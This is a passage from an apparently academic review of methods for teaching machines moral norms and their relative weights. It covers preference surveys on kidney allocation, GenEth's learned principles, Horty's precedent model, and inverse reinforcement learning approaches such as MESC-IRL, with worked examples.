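Other participants used something close to a strict ranking with thresholds. One looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Others counted dependants only if they were young, so the importance of one feature depended on the rest of the case, as it did for illegal crossing in the Moral Machine. Participants also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some saw past drinking as a sign of how well the patient would look after a new kidney, and others held it against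 the patient. Those two groups could agree about every patient in the survey but disagree about one who had since recovered.

These findings don't show that weighted models are wrong. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own, though they could not give exact numbers. A modeller can also keep the weighted sum but change its features, by scoring whether someone has dependants instead of how many, or by adding a term for young dependants. Agrawal and colleagues improved their Moral Machine model in much the same way. The interviews help show which terms to add, but they cover only three choices per person, and people's explanations may not be what drove those choices.

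*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns such rules from a person's choices, feature by feature. It predicted kidney decisions at least as well as other approaches. Where its accuracy is only similar, any benefit would have to come from rules that people can recognise and correct, or from better predictions in unfamiliar cases.

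### Better ways of asking

Asking people the same question repeatedly is the most useful way to tell whether a split in the answers comes from disagreement between people or from indecision within them. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' disputed pairs, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A. People gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if everyone had chosen at random. The near-even split therefore came mostly from two opposing groups who were each fairly sure of their choice.

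This favours fitting weights to each person before combining weights across people. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which used two weeks of kidney-allocation choices, found that individual models predicted better than group ones. But many people drop out. Of the 1,410 people in the larger kidney study, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks, and they may not be typical.

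An "undecided" option is easy to add and worth including, provided that researchers don't count it as half a vote for each side. A follow-up question could separate "they are equally bad" from "nobody should decide on this basis". The second answer doesn't imply that the costs are equal, and is closer to a norm against using the feature at all.

Reported uncertainty is useful too. Six of the 20 people interviewed lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and some wanted to know more about the patients first. It would be better to keep such answers and use a lower value of $\beta$ for them, so that the model treats them as noisier evidence. Close calls show where one wrong starts to outweigh another, which a learner needs to know to judge how serious each is relative to the other. Discarding these answers would make predictions look better but lose that information.

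It is less clear that more time to reflect would make answers more stable. People spent longer on the answers they later contradicted, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that scores on tests of reflective thinking only weakly predicted who would change. Practice may help a little, since the correlation between successive ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.74 by the third round. Having to give reasons can also change people's minds, as it did for four of the people interviewed.

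Later answers are not always better, though. Many participants in the larger kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and a researcher cannot tell which from their choices alone. The researcher could show people their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone who defends the later answer with a reason has probably changed their mind, and someone who can't pick either may find the two patients' claims about equal.

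## Inferring priorities from verdicts on particular cases

Fitting weights takes many answers, but a single verdict can establish a priority if the person giving it explains which facts decided it. If a nurse says that a robot was right to enter an occupied bathroom because there was a fire, the robot can infer that the fire took priority over privacy, without knowing what share of nurses would agree. Working out how far that priority extends to other cases is the hard part.

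The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have *prima facie duties*, each of which we should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it in the circumstances. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm, and improving oneself. Ross considered avoiding harm stronger than doing good, but he gave the list no fixed order and left conflicts to the intuition of whoever faces them. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that people could then justify doing whatever they liked by declaring that the duty supporting it was the strongest. They propose collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a machine find a principle that fits the verdicts.

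### Principles learned from ethicists' verdicts

The MedEthEx system advises health workers whose patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a separate score for preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction).

In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores 2, 2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting scores −2, −2 and 2. The refusal is fully autonomous, so the right action is to accept it. Anderson and colleagues subtract the wrong action's scores from the right action's to describe the case as (−4, −4, 3). In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient is convinced,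 against clear evidence, that the cancer is gone. Here the worker should try again, and the difference is (2, 2, −2).

From four of the 18 possible cases, MedEthEx learned to challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to any harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. This principle also gives the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

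Anderson and colleagues say that a weighted sum of duties could not express such relationships, which is true with these scores. If the weights are $h$ for harm, $b$ for benefit and $a$ for autonomy, the antibiotic case requires $3a > 4(h + b)$ and the chemotherapy case requires $a < h + b$, and no positive weights satisfy both. But the conclusion depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would agree with the learned principle in all 18 cases.

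*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later system that lets ethicists add duties and widen the scales as they enter cases. Both systems use *inductive logic programming*, which learns general rules from positive and negative examples. Each verdict supplies a positive example (the principle must favour the right action over the wrong one) and a negative example (it must not favour the wrong action over the right one). GenEth starts with a principle that favours every action over every other, then raises the minimum score difference for each duty until the principle no longer favours any wrong action. If this excludes a right action, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it.

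One set of cases concerns when a car should take control from its driver. In the first, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. Taking control and leaving the driver in control differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so GenEth learns to prefer any action that is at most one point worse for autonomy. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. Taking over is two points better for staying in lane but two points worse for autonomy, so the first principle wrongly rejects it. GenEth then revises the principle to prefer an action if it is better for staying in lane, or if it is at most one point worse on each duty.

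After six cases, the principle has five clauses. An action is preferable if any of these holds:

- it is better for staying in lane
- it is better for preventing collisions
- it is better for preventing imminent harm to people
- it is better for keeping to the speed limit and at most one point worse for preventing harm
- it is at most one point worse for each of staying in lane, autonomy, speed and preventing harm

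The first and third clauses can conflict. Suppose the driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would keep the car in its lane but hit the pedestrian. Taking control is better for staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. None of the six cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm to a person, and the search can't compensate for the missing case. A verdict on such a case would correct the principle, but someone would have to think of the case first.

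To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and refusals of treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time, while the other four agreed 85% of the time. On every question, a majority agreed with GenEth. However, about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and the only two new driving questions concerned mild speeding and a bale of hay in the road. The test is therefore better evidence that ethicists agree about these cases than that GenEth's principles extend safely to other cases.

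### Verdicts as precedents

Common-law courts also have to extend old verdicts to new cases. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), John Horty argues that courts gradually build up a shared priority order among reasons, each contributing to it through the cases it decides. His model does not require a general principle for extending verdicts.

A *reason* in this model is a set of facts that all favour the same side. When a court decides a case, we can infer that it ranks the reason it relied on above every opposing reason present. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), gives the exact definition. If $X$ is the set of facts in the case and $R$ is the reason the court relied on, then for any reason $U$ for the losing side and any reason $V$ for the winning side,

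$$U < V \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U \subseteq X \text{ and } R \subseteq V$$

$V$ outranks $U$ if $U$ was present in the case and $V$ includes everything the court relied on. Later decisions must not contradict the rankings from earlier cases.

Suppose a household's robot finds a fire while the bathroom is occupied, and the family decide that it should enter because of the fire. "Fire" now ranks above "room occupied". If there is another fire while the room is occupied, and this time nobody answers the robot's knock, the robot must still enter, since waiting because the room is occupied would contradict the first decision. The family have not yet ranked "burst pipe" against "room occupied", so if a pipe has burst instead, either entering or waiting is consistent with the first decision. If they then say that the robot should wait, "room occupied" now also ranks above "burst pipe".

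The first decision does not settle every case with a fire, either. If the owner calls out that everything is under control, the family can tell the robot to wait, as long as they base the decision on that new fact. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. "Fire" would still outrank "room occupied" alone, but not "room occupied" and the owner's assurance together.

Giving a reason makes a verdict apply more widely. Suppose the family had first considered a fire in which nobody answered the knock. If they said only that the robot should enter, their verdict would apply only to later cases with both a fire and no answer. If they added that the fire was reason enough, the verdict would also apply to fires where the robot had not yet knocked. Many records contain only facts and outcomes, so Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* (2025), study the version without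 reasons, called the result model.

In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could build up their knowledge of norms this way. Morello and Ciabattoni describe the approach as learning norms from particular cases but storing them as explicit symbols. They imagine a robot whose users answer questionnaires about specific situations. The answers become precedents, which the robot must follow in new situations and use to explain what it does.

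Other work uses Horty's related logic of rules with exceptions. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) represents each moral reason as a rule that links a fact to an obligation, and settles conflicts with a partial order. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also describes a version in which further reasons determine the order, so the order can vary with context. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) has the machine select the reasons and priorities that apply in its current situation, and treats the resulting inference as the justification for its action.

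### When verdicts contradict each other

Horty's rule that later decisions must be consistent with earlier ones works only if the precedents are consistent to begin with. If two precedents conflict, no new decision can make the whole set consistent, so the rule would forbid every decision. Canavotto therefore studies a weaker rule that Horty had suggested, under which a new decision must not add any inconsistency, and proves that this rule always allows at least one decision.

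Suppose one parent says the robot should enter an occupied bathroom because of a fire, and the other says it should wait because the room is occupied. If the same facts arise again, the robot may do either. But if it also knocks and nobody answers, it must enter, because there is even more reason to enter than in the case where the first parent said to do so. The second parent's verdict does not cover this new case, because that parent was not considering a case in which nobody answered.

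Morello and Ciabattoni list three sources of contradictory verdicts: people have different values, one person may decide a borderline case differently on different days, or the description may leave out a fact that mattered. They also describe several ways a machine can respond: decline to decide when precedents conflict, follow the majority of applicable precedents, or give more weight to reliable precedents. A precedent is reliable if the other cases it applies to usually have the outcome it supports.

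Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (2025), tested these responses on 201 American court decisions about whether police had grounds to detain a driver on suspicion of carrying drugs. They repeatedly trained each method on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, and compared the results with a random forest's. The scores below weight both outcomes equally, and 1 is perfect. In the last column, a method that could not decide a case defaulted to the more common outcome, that the police had grounds.

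| Method | Cases decided | Score on decided cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide only if precedents agree | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Follow the majority of precedents | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weigh precedents by reliability | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first method's high score comes partly from skipping the hard cases. Across all cases, the methods score nearly the same, and with only 201 decisions, such small gaps don't show that any method is better. Using precedents did not lower accuracy much here. But the courts' data contain only facts that favour suspicion, so this test was simpler than one set in a household where facts favour both sides.

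### Precedents compared with fitted weights

Fitted weights are less affected by careless answers. People sometimes depart from their usual choice, as they did in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies. One slip barely changes a weight based on hundreds of answers, but under Horty's original rule, a single slip about the bathroom could require the robot to wait outside during fires. GenEth has the same weakness because its principle has to fit every verdict. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit keep Ross's idea of competing reasons but estimate the reasons' weights from verdicts on cases. They report accuracy of at least 95% under reasonable conditions, and at least 80% when learning from a small share of the possible cases. They also found that noisy verdicts made little difference to accuracy.

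However, some verdicts conflict because the case descriptions omit a relevant distinction, not because of noise. If people tell a robot to enter when they picture flames and to wait when they picture burnt toast, "fire" should be two separate facts. A logistic model would treat the mixed verdicts as evidence that fire and privacy matter about equally. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth instead prompts the ethicist for a missing duty or a finer scale. In the court records, "vehicle contents suggest drugs" could likewise mean a strong smell of marijuana, which tended to convince judges, or syringes, which tended not to.

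Precedents also give more specific explanations than weights do, because a robot can point to the earlier verdict it followed and the reason for it. When Morello and colleagues weighed precedents by reliability and dropped redundant ones, their method cited an average of 2.47 precedents per decision, few enough for a person to check. But these explanations are reliable only if people state their real reasons. If the family said "because of the fire" but actually decided because of the owner's silence, the robot will apply their verdict to cases they never meant it to cover.

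Weighted models usually cover more new cases, because they can rank a burst pipe against an intrusion even when people have only compared each of them with something else. Horty's model leaves that pair unranked, because each ranking has to come from a single case. Leaving the question open is useful when the robot has time to ask, but it needs a default when water is pouring through the ceiling.

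Neither precedents nor GenEth's principles provide violation costs. A robot that knows only that "fire" ranks above "room occupied" cannot determine whether a 1-in-20 chance of fire justifies entering. Anderson and Anderson suggest that probability affects an action's scores rather than being a separate duty. A small risk of harm could therefore score lower than a certain harm, but GenEth has no rule for how much lower.

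## Learning violation costs from behaviour that includes violations

Verdicts and precedents can show how norms rank, but behaviour can also show how large their violation costs are. If someone usually keeps off the grass but cuts across it when late for a train, we can tell roughly how much time the norm is worth to them. If they never crossed it, we would learn only that nothing so far had been worth the violation. If people never made mistakes, each walk round the lawn would set a lower limit on the violation cost, and each crossing would set an upper limit.

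Suppose a sign asks people to keep off a lawn, crossing it saves 3 minutes, and 20% of walkers cross. Let each minute be worth 1 unit and let $c$ be the cost of breaking the norm. Crossing then has a net advantage of $3 - c$, and the logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1$ gives

$$3 - c = \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} = -\ln 4, \qquad c = 3 + \ln 4 \approx 4.4$$

If crossing saved 10 minutes, its advantage would be 5.6, and the rule predicts that over 99% of walkers would cross.

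Surveys that ask which of two wrongs is worse don't give the costs a zero point. Here, walking round breaks no norm, so its violation cost is zero, and the minutes supply a unit. A machine can therefore multiply the 4.4 by a probability or compare it with other uses of time. The figure depends on how consistent the walkers are. With $\beta = 2$, the same 20% crossing rate would imply a cost of 3.7. A second lawn where crossing saves 5 minutes would help determine $\beta$, because 65% of walkers should cross it if $\beta = 1$ and 93% if $\beta = 2$.

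A robot can use the learned cost to decide when to cross, without copying the walkers. If the cost is 4.4 minutes, a delivery robot should never cross to save 3 minutes and always cross to save 5. If it imitated the walkers, it would cross 20% of the time to save 3 minutes, even though that saving is less than the cost of crossing.

### Weights for norms that are already written down

*Inverse norm conflict resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) reverses their planner's task. It takes norms written in temporal logic and a record of someone's behaviour, and looks for norm weights that would make that behaviour close to the best available.

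The algorithm first has to keep track of history. The norm "Once the owner has said stop, never speak again" forbids speech only after the order, even if the room looks the same before and after. The algorithm turns each norm into an *automaton*, a state machine that reads events one by one and records the history relevant to the norm. It then combines the automata with the original MDP into a *product MDP*, in which "in the hall, no order yet" and "in the hall, told to stop" are separate states.

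Next, it goes through the recorded trajectories and estimates how often the demonstrator took each action in each combined state. This is the observed policy, $\pi_o$. It then picks trial weights $w$, and the planner computes the policy $\pi_w$ that minimises violation cost under them. The algorithm compares the two policies by their relative entropy, which for a single state is

$$D = \sum_a \pi_o(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_o(a)}{\pi_w(a)}$$

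The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the demonstrator more often takes actions that are improbable under the trial weights. To minimise it, the algorithm adjusts the weights using fixed-point iteration and gradient descent, two standard methods for improving an estimate step by step.

Suppose a caretaker finds the hall dirty at night. Vacuuming at once breaks the quiet-hours norm for one step, and waiting until morning leaves the hall dirty for three steps. The caretaker vacuums at once on 25% of such nights. Cleanliness has weight 1, and the trial policy follows the logistic rule. If quiet has a trial weight of 3, the two options have the same violation cost, the trial policy vacuums at once half the time, and the divergence is 0.13. A weight of 6 is too high and gives a divergence of 0.24. At a weight of 4.1, the trial policy vacuums at once on 25% of nights,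 as the caretaker does, and the divergence is zero.

The logistic rule matters in this example because a strictly optimal policy would vacuum every night or never, unless the costs were exactly equal. If it never vacuumed, its divergence from a caretaker who sometimes does would be infinite, and a small change in the weight would usually leave the policy and the divergence unchanged.

The method also requires the designer to specify, as norms, everything that might influence the demonstrator's behaviour. If "keep off the lawn" were the only norm, no positive weight could explain why a demonstrator crosses the lawn, because walking round it would always have the lowest violation cost. Saving time would have to be a norm too, with its own weight. Each added norm can multiply the number of combined states, which slows the planner and leaves more states that the demonstrator never visited.

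Kasenberg reports that the planner behaved as its developers thought it should in every simulated domain they tried. This supports their definition of violation cost, but it doesn't show that the inverse algorithm can recover a person's weights, especially since several sets of weights often fit the same behaviour. Kasenberg also planned to combine the algorithm with one that learns the norms themselves, so designers would not have to supply them.

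### Penalties on top of a known goal

When the reward for the demonstrator's goal is known, a learner can treat the norms as unknown penalties subtracted from that reward. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, MESC-IRL (Max Entropy Inverse Soft Constraint IRL), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and developed it further in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022). In MESC-IRL, the penalty is a weighted sum of features such as where the agent is, how it moves and what colour the square is.

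The method assumes that better trajectories are exponentially more likely. If $R(\tau)$ is the goal reward of trajectory $\tau$, $\phi(\tau)$ counts how often each feature occurs in it, and $\omega$ lists the penalties, then approximately

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau) - \omega\cdot\phi(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

The product on the right covers the luck involved in moving from state to state. This is the *maximum-entropy* model, and it extends the logistic choice rule from single options to whole trajectories. MESC-IRL looks for the penalties that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change them, is

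$$\nabla_\omega = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi(\tau)]$$

If the model predicts more violations than the demonstrators commit, the penalty should go up. On the lawn, a model with no penalty predicts that 95% of walkers will cross. Only 20% of the demonstrators do, so the gradient is 0.75 and the penalty rises. The two rates match at a penalty of 4.4, the same answer as before. The penalty is in minutes because the goal reward is.

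Knowing the goal helps the learner distinguish actions people avoid from actions they have no use for. Glazier and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that adjusts the reward according to how often people take each action. The earlier method is likely to infer many constraints that don't exist, since people may rarely take an action simply because it doesn't help them reach the goal.

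Like the logistic rule, the maximum-entropy model is sensitive to the number of options. If there were two equally quick paths across the lawn and one path round it, matching the same 20% would require a penalty of 3 + ln 8, or about 5.1, even though the walkers respect the norm no more than before.

Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty $r$ into a probability that the corresponding move is forbidden:

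$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - \sigma)/\sigma}}$$

Here $\sigma$ combines the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. A penalty equal to $\sigma$ gives a probability of 50%, and one three times as large gives 88%. The paper uses this probability to compare constraints across environments with different scales, and as a measure of confidence. It is a poor measure of confidence because it depends on the size of the penalty rather than the amount of evidence for it. A mild norm confirmed by a million demonstrations could still get a low probability, while a move with no penalty gets 27%.

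They tested the method on grids of 81 squares. Each straight move subtracted 4 from the total reward, each diagonal move subtracted about 5.7, and reaching the goal added 10. Six squares were blue, six were green and six others chosen at random were constrained. Every penalty was 50. The start and goal were at least eight moves apart. In the harder version, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The demonstrations came from computer planners that were given the true penalties.

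In ten sets of 100 demonstrations, MESC-IRL's errors fell sharply as the number of demonstrations increased. With the best setting for counting errors, it almost never found a constraint where there was none. The 2021 paper reports that it also rarely underestimated the probability of a real one. The 2022 paper drops that second measure as misleading, because demonstrations contain little or no information about squares that no sensible route goes near. On a separate grid with hard constraints, the method performed about as well as, or slightly better than, the best earlier method.

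These results show that MESC-IRL can find where the penalties are, but they are much weaker evidence that it can measure their size. A penalty of 50 equals the cost of twelve and a half straight moves, and few detours on such a small grid are that long. A good planner would therefore almost always take the detour, and most violations probably came from failed moves rather than from trade-offs. Every penalty was also the same size, so the tests could not show whether the method can distinguish serious violations from minor ones.

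In a third test, the researchers checked whether penalties learned on one grid help on another. They moved the start, the goal, the colours and the constrained squares, and provided 50 new demonstrations. Over 50 repetitions, a learner that began with the old penalties earned more reward and matched the demonstrations more closely than one that began without them. One advantage of attaching penalties to features rather than places is that a penalty on blue squares still applies when the blue squares move.

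### Mixing and switching between goal and norms

The 2021 paper keeps two policies, one that ignores the constraints and one that respects them, and studies how to combine them, although a machine that has the penalties could instead maximise the goal reward minus the penalties. The paper's preferred method uses a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory. Attention jumps at random between the two policies, and each jump adds to the running scores of the actions that the newly attended policy favours. The machine takes the action with the highest score.

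People tend to choose a compromise more often than either extreme, and the psychological model can reproduce this tendency while averaging cannot. Suppose the goal policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average leaves the middle action at 1/3, so it can never be more likely than both of the others. Across 100 random grids, the psychological model also reached the goal in fewer steps and violated fewer constraints than averaging did.

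It is unclear why a machine meant to follow norms should mix the policies. The learned penalty already includes the trade-off with the goal, so adding a policy that ignores the penalty counts the goal twice. The paper's results fit this, since behaviour moved further from the demonstrations as the goal policy gained weight. Glazier and colleagues instead aim to mirror human decisions, including irrational ones, and to alert people to their errors. They planned experiments with human decision makers but had not run them.

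An earlier system for the video game Pac-Man, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), switches between policies rather than mixing them. As Glazier and colleagues describe it, one policy plays for the best score, and the other follows an ethical reward learned from demonstrations with IRL. A *bandit* algorithm, which learns from experience which option gives the most reward, chooses between them. Glazier and colleagues object that nobody can extract the separate constraints from this system or transfer them to another setting. They add that switching does not necessarily serve both aims jointly. On the lawn, one policy would take a walker straight across and the other all the way round. A walker who weighed time against the norm might cut off just a corner, a route that neither policy would produce.

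### Learning the norm as well as its cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz also developed a *norm inference* algorithm, which searches for the norm itself. It looks for a short temporal logic formula that the demonstrator violates much less than random behaviour would. A rule against leaving a locked building would score poorly, because random behaviour wouldn't violate it either. A norm can still score well if the demonstrator violates it a few times, as long as random behaviour would violate it far more often.

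*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compared this approach with IRL. In its main example, a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records any signal at that step and whether the robot provided care at the previous step. A planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Across 500 trials, the robot that learned from these demonstrations by IRL did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

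Kasenberg and colleagues blame IRL's lack of memory, because the current state does not record which signal came last. But a robot could obey this norm without extra memory by following each signal when it came and otherwise repeating its previous action, which the state records. The IRL algorithm did not find this solution because it assigned rewards to the six states and none to actions. The robot's actions do not affect later signals, so under such rewards the same action is best in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, would be wrong about half the time, which matches the results. With rewards for pairs of states and actions, IRL could have represented the correct behaviour.

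Their broader argument holds despite this problem. Some norms depend on events that leave no trace in the current state, such as a promise made last week. Designers could add those events to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that knowing which events to add is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Norm inference builds the memory that each candidate norm needs, but someone must still supply basic facts such as "consent given", and searching through formulas is slow. The consent norm is so complex that finding it would take a long time, so the comparison shows that one version of IRL fails, not that norm inference succeeds.

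In a second experiment, the demonstrators had no norms. They moved around a grid of 16 squares, each with a random reward, and norm inference looked for rules in their behaviour. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues see this as a strength, because one can predict what an agent does by describing it as if it followed norms. But a robot that has to learn a community's norms could mistake a preference for a norm. If residents prefer one corridor, the algorithm may infer a norm against using the other, even though nobody would object if the robot used it.

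More recent methods learn exceptions as well as costs. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns readable constraints from expert behaviour using inductive logic programming, the technique behind GenEth. The system adds each constraint to a reinforcement learner's reward as a penalty, and can later form exceptions to the constraint. Suppose everyone who crosses the lawn is helping an injured person. A single cost would make the norm look weak in every case, whereas "keep off unless someone is hurt" would explain the crossings and keep the norm strong otherwise. The system is also interactive, which Deane and Ray report helps it reach accurate norms sooner.

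### Judgments, slips and vices

Treating learned costs as a guide to what a machine should do assumes that people who violate a norm knew it, weighed it, and judged that something else mattered more. A driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has made such a judgment. A camera might record the same speed for a driver who missed a sign hidden by a hedge, which is a slip, or for one who speeds every night for fun because the police never patrol that road, which is a vice.

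The logistic rule allows for some error, but it assumes that errors become rarer as they become more costly, and many slips do not follow this pattern. Suppose 15% of walkers never notice the sign and cross the lawn regardless. Then, of every 100 walkers, 85 notice it and only 5 of those cross, so the true cost of the norm to those who notice is 3 + ln 16, or about 5.8, rather than 4.4. More observations of the same lawn would not reveal the mistake, but observations where crossing saves 5 minutes might, because the learner would predict that 65% of walkers cross and only 42% would.

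MESC-IRL does account for accidents when it is given their frequency. If a failed move carries the demonstrator onto a penalised square, the model already includes a chance of such failures, so it doesn't infer a low penalty for that square. But no one can supply the rate at which people overlook signs. In the experiments by Glazier and colleagues and by Kasenberg and colleagues, computer planners produced the demonstrations, so the experiments didn't test learning from careless or selfish demonstrators.

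Vices are harder to detect than slips because they respond to incentives much as judgments do. Someone who parks in a disabled bay to save ten minutes, but not to save one, behaves as the logistic rule predicts. The learned cost may accurately measure how much that driver values the norm, but it is weak evidence of how wrong the community thinks the parking is. It may also include fear of a fine. If the town stopped issuing fines, more people would park in the bay and the learned cost would fall, even if everyone disapproved as much as before.

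Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that ethical appraisal involves counterfactuals, which simple models of behaviour leave out. One could ask whether the driver would still have parked there if a disabled driver had been waiting, or would defend the choice to that person. Bystanders' reactions would also help, because people tend to excuse the dash to the hospital and condemn the nightly speeding.

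Even with such evidence, a researcher cannot simply delete the bad violations. This works for walkers who missed the sign, because they all crossed, so deleting their crossings removes them from the data entirely. Selfish walkers cross on some days and go round on others, when crossing would save them too little time. If the researcher deletes only their crossings, the days they went round will still count as respect for the norm, and the estimated cost of violating it will be too high. The researcher would have to exclude selfish walkers altogether, and would need a way to identify them other than by whether they crossed.

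## Why ordinary demonstrations leave priorities undetermined

The walkers at the lawn had to give up either time or a norm, so their choices showed how much they valued the norm. Most demonstrations involve no such choice. A carer might spend a month knocking on doors, mopping up spills and greeting visitors without breaking any norm. This behaviour has zero violation cost under any positive weights, so no amount of it can distinguish a carer who gives safety a hundred times the weight of privacy from one who does the reverse.

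Slips could in principle help us estimate a norm's weight. Under the logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1$, someone who gains nothing by breaking a norm still breaks it 12% of the time if its weight is 2, and 5% of the time if its weight is 3. But many slips, like overlooking a sign, do not depend on the norm's weight.

When a demonstrator resolves a conflict between two norms, the choice gives only an inequality between their weights. If the carer walks in on the owner because of smoke, safety must weigh more than privacy, but the weights could be 2.1 and 2 or 200 and 2. Cases with smaller risks narrow the range. If the same carer knocks instead of walking in when the chance of harm is only 1 in 20, safety must weigh less than 20 times as much as privacy.

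Even a complete set of choices between pairs of norms does not determine what a robot should do when one norm conflicts with several others at once. Suppose safety, privacy and politeness have weights of 3, 2 and 1.5. If safety weighed 5 instead, every choice between two single violations would be the same. Now suppose the owner is in the bath, on the phone to a relative, and a heater is too close to a towel. Going in violates privacy and politeness, which have a combined weight of 3.5, while staying out violates safety. The robot should therefore stay out if safety weighs 3 and go in if it weighs 5.

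Counting how often people choose each option would not solve this. The logistic rule depends only on differences in cost, and weights of 8, 5 and 4.5 have the same differences as 5, 2 and 1.5. Both sets therefore predict the same percentages for every pair of single breaches. Yet the robot should stay out under the first set, where going in costs 9.5 and staying out costs 8, and go in under the second, where the costs are 3.5 and 5. With ten norms, there are 28,501 possible comparisons between one group of norms and another. Many of the results can be inferred from others, but the 45 comparisons between single norms are not enough to determine the rest.

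Conflicts are also rare in the records of competent people, because competent people tend to avoid them. A good carer moves the heater before running the bath. If a conflict threatens on one day in 100 and foresight prevents nine out of ten, a learner will see one conflict in 1,000 days. The conflicts it sees will be unusual, since most will come from sudden emergencies or from people who plan badly. The effort people put into avoiding conflicts is some evidence of how much a breach matters, because nobody would spend ten minutes preventing something that mattered less than ten minutes of effort. But in a conflict the carer would break whichever norm was less serious to break, so the precautions put a lower limit on the seriousness of that breach and don't show how much worse the other one would be.

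### What more data can and cannot settle

The same problem arises when learning rewards in general. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy: any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, these include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to select one reward from those that fit. Such rules always produce an answer, but where the carer's behaviour doesn't show their priorities, the rule determines which priorities are inferred.

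Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit when people follow the logistic rule and take future consequences into account. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the observed probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the chance that it leads to state $s'$, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\lambda$ the amount of randomness in people's choices. For any function $v$ that assigns a value to being in each state, the reward

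$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces precisely the observed behaviour. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 300 independent facts, and 100 numbers remain free.

Demonstrations leave priorities undetermined because people choose an action partly for itself and partly for what it leads to, and their choices show only the combined cost. Suppose that entering without knocking always leads to a complaint, and that a carer acts as if the two together cost 4. The entry could cost 4 and the complaint nothing, or the reverse. The difference has no effect in this household. But with a resident who is unable to complain, a robot would still knock if it had learned the first version and would walk straight in if it had learned the second.

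Watching carers with both kinds of resident would separate the two explanations. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Observing two people with the same rewards but different discount rates can also be enough. The proof assumes that the learner knows the discount rates and the amount of randomness, and sees every action in every state. With conflicts between norms, that could take a very long time. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the rewards.

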